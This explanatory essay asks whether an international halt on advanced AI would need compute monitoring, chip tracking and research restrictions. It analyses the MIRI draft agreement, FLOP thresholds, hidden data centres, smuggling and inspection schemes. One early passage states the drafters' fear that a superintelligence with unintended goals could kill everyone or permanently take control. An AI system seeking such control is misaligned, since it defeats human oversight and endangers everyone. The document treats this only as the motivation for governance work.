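# Would Enforcing International Limits on AI Development Require Monitoring Computing Power and Restricting Research?

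## The argument for monitoring and the terms it uses

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap or halt the training of advanced AI systems. Under a halt, states would forbid further advances in general AI capability until certain conditions were met. The drafters mainly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that one with other goals could kill everyone or permanently take control. Their texts borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control, including declared sites, inspections and export controls.

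No agreement of this kind is in force as of October 2026. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist yet. Their plan would put the vast majority of the world's AI chips under inspection and make some AI research illegal. These are heavy demands, so it matters whether a limit on AI could hold without them.

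### Compute, verification and enforcement

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run an AI system. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which is easily confused with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed.

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large dataset, and follow it with shorter post-training runs that shape the model's behaviour and skills. The MIRI draft limits training and mostly leaves inference unrestricted, so that people could keep using the models they have. Scher and colleagues admit that this approach works only if states act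 early. Once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring of it, or not start it. Drafters would rather limit a system by what it can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before the training run, so they use compute as a proxy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists other properties that an inspector could check, such as the contents of the training data or the finished model's benchmark scores. Total compute has the advantage that a state can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run.

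The usual unit of hardware capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after the H100, an AI chip that the American firm NVIDIA sells to data centres. It equals 990 trillion FLOP per second (close to 10^15) in the 16-bit number format.

Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules, and enforcement is what states do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at the other. Shavit designs his inspection system against a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat only if it can go on looking compliant. Good inspections deter such a party but do little about a government that expels the inspectors and trains its model openly. For that case, Scher and colleagues rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, direct disruption of the project. Much of the technical literature leaves out enforcement.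 For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification measures in eight proposals but ends its analysis at the detection of a violation, without specifying a response.

### Five steps from danger to monitoring

The case for monitoring chips and restricting research runs like this:

1. One developer anywhere could build the dangerous system, so limits must bind every actor capable of building it.
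2. Rivals do not trust each other, so each must be able to verify that the others comply.
3. Compute is the most observable input to AI development, so inspectors must monitor the chips.
4. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in method, reduces the compute that a given capability takes. States must therefore either monitor ever smaller clusters of chips or restrict the research that produces the improvements.
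5. Methods spread by publication, so states must restrict publication as well.

The list is reconstructed from several texts, and its parts entered the debate at different times. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME magazine, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He expected everyone to die if anyone went ahead, which is the starkest version of the list's first step. Scher and colleagues (2025) later argued that a partial halt would fail and estimated how soon other developers would catch up. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months if the US stopped alone, and that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years if the US and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere.

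How strict this first step has to be depends on how bad a single failure would be. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside it. Scher and colleagues allow no such exceptions because they consider one superintelligence held by a non-signatory about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who worries mostly about lost jobs, or about criminals with AI tools, could accept an agreement that a few states evade.

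Shavit supplied much of the reasoning about distrust and chips. Rival companies or countries might all prefer to test more carefully, or to give up a particularly dangerous type of model, but race anyway because none of them can check whether the others are holding back. States have solved this problem before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors visit its missiles at random, and in return it could be sure that the US was keeping to the same limits.

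Chips are the natural thing to inspect because large training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, at sites that are hard to overlook. Code and data are much harder to detect. Shavit wants the chips themselves to keep occasional records of what they were training because, from outside, a run that produces a medical assistant looks the same as one that produces a tool for criminals. He acknowledges that his system would not catch small training runs or runs on consumer hardware, and could do nothing about a model that has already been trained and copied. It also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing very large runs. The argument's third step compares compute with other inputs, and compute may be the easiest to observe without being the only one worth observing. The MIRI draft also draws on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers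 and espionage.

The drafters have changed how they deal with better algorithms since 2023. Yudkowsky's article called for states to cap training compute, keep lowering the cap as training methods improved, and track every GPU sold (GPUs are the processors that do most AI training). Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, put the same approach into a draft treaty. The draft bans systems above 10^24 FLOP, requires regulation above 10^21, and has the parties review the ban at least once a year because, he writes, dangerous systems will need less compute over time. None of its fourteen articles restricts research as such.

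Two years later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI no longer thought a falling ceiling was enough. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters at the same rate, until consumer computers came within scope. Shavit had already ruled out monitoring those, since it would mean policing what private citizens do on their own machines. Because monitoring ever smaller clusters would at some point stop being an option, Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose restricting research.

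They think any tolerable verification regime could last only "a few years" if progress continued at the historical rate. A two-year halt might therefore be enforceable by lowering the compute threshold over time, but the halt they have in mind could last decades. They argue that even a short halt would need research restrictions, because progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps and a different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. But the size of those risks is uncertain, and they support a research ban less firmly than the steady trend does.

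The fifth step, restricting publication, follows easily from a research ban. Unlike AI chips, methods can cross borders without being physically shipped, so one paper can reduce the compute that every reader needs, including readers in countries outside the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, no signatory may conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research, so the ban covers publication as well as the research itself. A state that kept lowering the threshold instead would not need to censor papers, but each important paper would force it to lower the threshold sooner.

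### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turn the conclusion of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, into a fifteen-article international agreement. The signatories promise not to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Because nobody knows how close to superintelligence it is safe to get, they also give up activities that materially advance toward it.

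An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, governs by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, coordinates inspections and updates the technical definitions. Its Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other articles require chip factories to be monitored and deny AI chips to countries that stay outside the coalition. A state must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and during that time the coalition may act to ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

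The draft lets anyone train a model without oversight if the run uses less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first report the run, with its code, its data and an estimate of its total compute. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. One passage of the commentary describes reporting without approval, but the article and MIRI's *Summary* both require approval. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training. The Technical Body can grant exceptions for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

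The draft sets a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for banning post-training because many large models are already open-weight. Their developers have published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose parameters are public. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, to try to prevent large modifications.

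The hardware limit requires each state to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work on a job together, so an owner cannot avoid the requirement by spreading them over several rooms. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

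One formula connects the hardware limit to the training limits:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, after losses such as time spent waiting for data. Suppose a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate they need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, and a utilisation of 50%. These assumptions are more favourable to the cheat and shorten the times to 7.3 days and two years.

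On either set of numbers, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips can reach the monitoring threshold easily, but reaching the general ban's threshold would take a very long time. The post-training ban is easier to break, because the same chips reach its limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the slower assumptions and about ten weeks on the MIRI authors' own. A small group could therefore break that rule with a cluster that inspectors never visit. The draft forbids using small clusters this way, but enforcement would have to rely on tips and intelligence. Its authors say the hardware limit might need to be lowered, for example to eight H100-equivalents, which would double these times.

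They also describe all their numbers as best guesses that need further study. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the same thresholds but a different governing body, a fifteen-seat council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most matters by majority. According to a note in the draft, sixteen chips is twice the number described in the book as clearly safe.

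### How strict the proposed limits are

Koopmanschap and Barten collect the thresholds from four proposals: the MIRI draft; Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; Miotti and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path*; and Aguirre (2025), *Keep the Future Human*. "Regulated" means subject to approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft, and requiring a licence in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The last column applies the formula above, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

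| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed regulated above | H100s needed to reach the training ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100-equivalents | about 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given | about 2,900 |
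| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | about 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | about 290,000 |

The conversions into H100s are rough, since the proposals may not all count operations in the same number format.

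DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is three times the threshold for MIRI's ban but below the other three. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to train those 30 again in the same way. The bans in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal start at a hundred times 10^25 FLOP, so licensed developers could still train models well beyond that mark.

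The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, even among people who broadly share the same fear. Miotti's own proposals span that whole range. His 2023 treaty set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and his 2025 proposal with colleagues sets it at 10^27. This may be partly because *A Narrow Path* also relies on a cap on computing speed. Hardware at its limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, again at 40% utilisation, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. That lengthens the breakout time, the time a party needs to build a forbidden system after it decides to break the agreement. At Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take about nine and a half months.

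A low threshold leaves more margin for better algorithms, but it is much harder to police. A violator would have to hide about 290,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but only about 290 to reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 12-metre container can house a hundred H100s, so three containers would be enough for the smaller run. They consider data centres mostly detectable only if they hold at least about 10,000 H100s.

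## Tracking chips and finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of a monitoring regime into three problems: bringing new chips into monitored facilities as factories produce them, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for a forbidden run. Checking what a chip is running is a technical field of its own, and inspectors can do it only after they have located the chip.

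Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips and the checks on known ones to keep working even if the compute threshold falls a long way. They think the search for undeclared chips will fail first, because a lower threshold means inspectors must look for smaller data centres, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary ones.

### New chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms supply this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

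An inspectorate could therefore station people at a small number of plants and record every chip made there. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. States refuse transfers to any other destination by default, and they halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If the tracking broke down, states could stop making AI chips altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this regime sufficient given today's supply chain, but they assess only its technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which could well arise before any technical problem.

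Secret factories are not currently a realistic way around these controls, because plants for frontier chips are too large and complex to build unnoticed. New manufacturing processes have also taken decades to mature, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell far enough, simpler chips would be sufficient and a secret plant would become more practical. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a plant to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Theft in transit also becomes a bigger worry at low thresholds, since a thief needs fewer chips.

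Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because it has the most important chip factories and China claims it as territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

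Under the MIRI draft, each state must submit a register of all its clusters above the hardware limit and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where they exist, and the connections between them. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and get approval from the Coalition Technical Body, and inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body has certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could write off chips that still work.

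The register does not cover small numbers of loose chips. For those, the draft asks states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip as powerful as an H100 but decided against it, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters.

### Checking that a chip is where the register puts it

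A register can go out of date the day after an inspection. One remedy is to check the chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

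Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Thailand or China, but not which building it is in, so inspectors would still have to visit. If a chip stopped replying, they would know only that something was wrong.

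The United States is moving towards making such checks compulsory for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who sits on the House science committee, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

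On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that confirmation.

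Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about half of one per cent of them. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery.

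The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026, but it had become likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two related bills were going into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment that firms like ASML can sell there.

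The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, finds that "periodic" on-site audits could satisfy the version a House committee passed in March, and that the requirement could take up to a year to begin. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand. The objection seems right for an arms control agreement, where the chip owner may be a government with a strong motive to cheat.

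### What US export controls show about leakage

The US has also begun to regulate chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia without importing anything, and a location check would find every chip where it is supposed to be. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The requirement applies worldwide and can extend to chips that a data centre has already installed. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,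 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

An H100 counts as 15,840 of those units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the previous section, that many chips would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft bans training. A Chinese company could therefore stay just inside the American limit and still break the proposed agreement in under six weeks. An agreement to stop training everywhere would need a much lower limit than the Commerce Department's, which was set to keep large amounts of computing power from rivals.

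Smuggling cases give some idea of how reliable export paperwork is when demand for chips is strong. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment accuses him of naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not require a licence at the time, and then shipping the servers on to China.

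The indictment mentions a $7.6 million purchase of 27 H100 servers. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the order contained 216 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half months. At the same price, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s, although some of the chips in the case were older A100s.

A larger case involves the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder and others sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok and had them delivered to China, using dummy servers to satisfy compliance officers. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, as NDTV Profit reports in *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space that so many servers would need. Nvidia disagrees and says a start-up's growth plan is no cause for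 suspicion. Either way, comparing purchases with available electricity is a simple check, and other governments are starting to collect the data for it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips have been smuggled. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Engadget) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that US officials believe China has smuggled in at least 115,000 restricted chips. This estimate is unverified, and that many chips would be a small share of world supply, but they would fill a very large data centre. *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed* (Business Today) reports that the US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations.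 But prosecution is slow. Most of the shipments in the Lui case date from 2023 and 2024, at least two years before his arrest.

These cases do not directly predict how an international agreement would work, because the US is trying to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them. Under the MIRI draft, China would help run the system, and owning an undeclared cluster would be a violation wherever the chips came from. If China complied, smugglers would lose their largest market. The American experience is a better guide to what would happen if China did not comply, or if another government wanted a secret stock of chips.

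### The chips that already exist

Even if every chip factory came under perfect supervision tomorrow, more than 20 million frontier AI chips would already be out in the world, and the largest training runs to date have used only a small fraction of that number. An agreement that tracked only new production would slow the growth of a secret project but leave it plenty of existing chips to use. Barnett of MIRI thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

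Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips are hard to account for. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, roughly, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

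If those million chips all matched an H100 and someone could run them together at 40% utilisation, they would take about 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the ban threshold in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal and the most permissive of the four. No one has shown that close to a million chips are in secret facilities, and many of the million probably belong to small companies that would declare them if the law required it. But the bound is too loose to rule out a violation of any of the proposed bans.

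Knowing who owns a chip is also not the same as knowing where it is. Epoch separately catalogued large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. These facilities house about 3 million frontier chips, or 15% of the world's total. Governments could find more, because Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. A state can compel companies to report their chips, go through distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send in the police when it suspects concealment.

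Scher and colleagues think these powers would find most chips. They suggest that states could start with the largest data centres, taking 10 days to declare and bring under monitoring all those above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. Locating the large sites might take only days or weeks. Moving chips from small sites into monitored facilities could take longer, since it may require building new space.

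All this assumes that each government wants to find the chips in its own territory. Barnett lists several reasons why a government might not. A state that expects a ban could stockpile chips before it takes effect. It might already have many chips in military data centres and refuse to let foreigners near them. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may have left no records for an honest government to follow. Even a government that has found all its chips must still convince its rivals, who will want more evidence than a completed register.

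Hidden chips become harder to find the longer tracking is delayed, because each year without it adds to the stock that inspectors would have to search for. If the regime successfully tracks new production, this search is a one-time task at the start of the agreement. Barnett considers wide proliferation of AI hardware effectively irreversible. Chips that a government has put in hidden facilities could in principle be brought back under control, but only with a great deal of political will.

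### What reveals a data centre

Large AI data centres are conspicuous mainly because of the heat they produce. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, all of which it must release as heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Yet the computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings of that size rarely need such equipment. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Satellites can detect this mismatch between building size and cooling equipment without the host state's permission.

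At 1,000 H100-equivalents the mismatch mostly disappears, because air-cooled chillers are enough for a one-megawatt site, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same machines. At 100 H100-equivalents, a container-sized site needs only the kind of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building. A government that is hiding something can also deny them access to its airspace.

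The best direct evidence on satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. It missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts and included a small university cluster. Four misses are too few to show that small sites cannot be detected, and they don't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to work. A real search would also have to examine a huge number of ordinary buildings, so the false alarm rate would matter as much as the miss rate.

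Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimated detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view from their own judgement. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

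Electricity records provide a second way to search. Data centres use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less at night. Some other customers have steady loads too, but investigators could work through the list of candidates drawing about 10 megawatts. It would include known data centres (between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, by one estimate), smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Smaller sites are harder to find, because a 100-chip site draws only about 100 kilowatts and the US alone has millions of customers of similar size. Utilities also have to hand over the records, so a foreign government may be unable to search them without the host country's help.

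Intelligence agencies have other methods, but these tend to work better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site nobody suspects. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, so an eavesdropper outside sees little of it. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment, but someone has to place them nearby. They may be especially useful for underground sites.

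People are in some ways a more promising source of information, because a data centre needs builders, suppliers and staff, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them incentives. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill with a comparable scheme for chip smuggling, which would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards work best against companies, because a technician at a secret government site risks much more by coming forward. Small sites also employ fewer people who could do so.

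Each source of evidence can miss sites that others reveal, so combining them narrows the search more than using any one alone. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. Deliberate concealment makes every source less likely to reveal a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

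### How quickly a hidden site could break the rules

The formula from the previous section gives the time a data centre at these detection limits would need to break a training ban. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^25 in about a month. On the faster assumptions that Scher and colleagues prefer, they take a little over a day and about 12 days.

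| H100s at the site | Power draw | Chance of finding it without concealment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very high | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | high | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | uncertain | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | low | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

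The times are based on the slower assumptions and on each site being a single cluster with no extra losses at scale. The detection chances roughly summarise the conclusions of Scher and colleagues and of Koopmanschap and Barten.

The available methods are fairly well suited to enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP. A violator would need to run about 100,000 H100s for most of a year, and such a site would probably be discovered before it finished. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposals, a site near the limit of satellite detection could exceed the threshold in about three days, and one with a tenth as many chips could do so in a month. Nobody could count on noticing a new site, confirming the suspicion and reacting in that time. Inspectors would have to find the hardware before anyone used it, which is why the draft forbids undeclared clusters.

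Scher and colleagues set the cap of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, so crossing it would not by itself create a dangerous system. A single secret three-day run would violate the agreement but might not threaten anyone, whereas a site that kept running for months could go well past the cap. How much margin remains depends on how fast the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls.

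### Challenge inspections

The search for data centres smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends mainly on the host state's own authorities. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government might sabotage the search on its own territory. One safeguard they propose is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. Their draft provides for 24 hours' notice and at most 20 such inspections a year per party. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows any member to request an inspection of any site in another member state.

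A day's notice is probably short enough to catch a violation at a large site. The owner could stop a training run at once but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment by the next day, and the undeclared chips alone would prove a violation. A site with 100 chips would be much easier to clear in time. Twenty visits a year are far too few to search at random, because the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Each inspection would have to follow a good lead from a satellite image, an informant or a spy.

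The political obstacles may be greater. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades since the treaty came into force. The threat alone may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also be unwilling to make a public accusation that an inspection might fail to support, or to invite one in return. Routine visits to declared sites, which involved no accusation, had a better record under START, whose parties carried out hundreds of them in the first few years.

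Article III of the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, to approve challenge inspections. As that article is worded, the US or China could block an inspection on its own soil, even though each would fear the other's hidden projects most. The other side would still learn something from a refusal, and under the draft both could keep watching with their own satellites and spies. But if a government refused to open a military site, its rival would have to guess whether it was hiding an AI project or protecting ordinary military secrets.

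## Checking what known chips are used for

Registering a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Chips that lawfully run existing models for the public, or do non-AI work such as climate modelling, could also carry out a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could settle most doubts about how a site uses its chips by reading its code and data, but few owners would let them. A rival could copy a stolen model at once, and militaries would have even more to hide. Designers of monitoring schemes have therefore looked for ways to check a computation without revealing the code or data.

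### Snapshots of a model in training

Much of the later work builds on the scheme Shavit published in 2023. A chip that is helping to train a model holds some of the model's parameters in memory. Every training step changes them, so their exact values depend on the data and settings used so far. A copy of even a small part of the model therefore identifies the training run that produced it.

The scheme uses these fingerprints as follows:

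1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip briefly and copies the parameters in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short string that identifies the copy without revealing it, and keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load fake parameters just before each copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model at regular intervals (checkpoints).
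3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to the copied parameters. Inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from one to the next, and compare their result with the developer's. Small differences are normal because of noise in the hardware.
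5. If the transcript holds up, inspectors use it to work out the run's total compute and to check any other rules.

The repeat training takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript. The transcript itself enters the trusted cluster later, and the inspectors learn only whether it matched the hashes and passed the tests.

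Inspectors could check only a sample of chips, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a violation. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. In this estimate, the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors examine 232,000 of them a year. They would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

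A lower threshold takes more inspectors, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Suppose inspectors had to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP across the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts, and each chip matched an H100. By Shavit's formula, they would have to check about 1.5 million chips a year, which would take 1,500 inspectors at his rate of 1,000 chips each. Governments could afford that, but the delay is a bigger problem, since the guarantee of detection covers only runs that reach twice the limit, and the evidence may arrive a month after the run has finished. Inspectors could catch runs earlier by trying to detect them at a fraction of the limit, but they would need larger samples.

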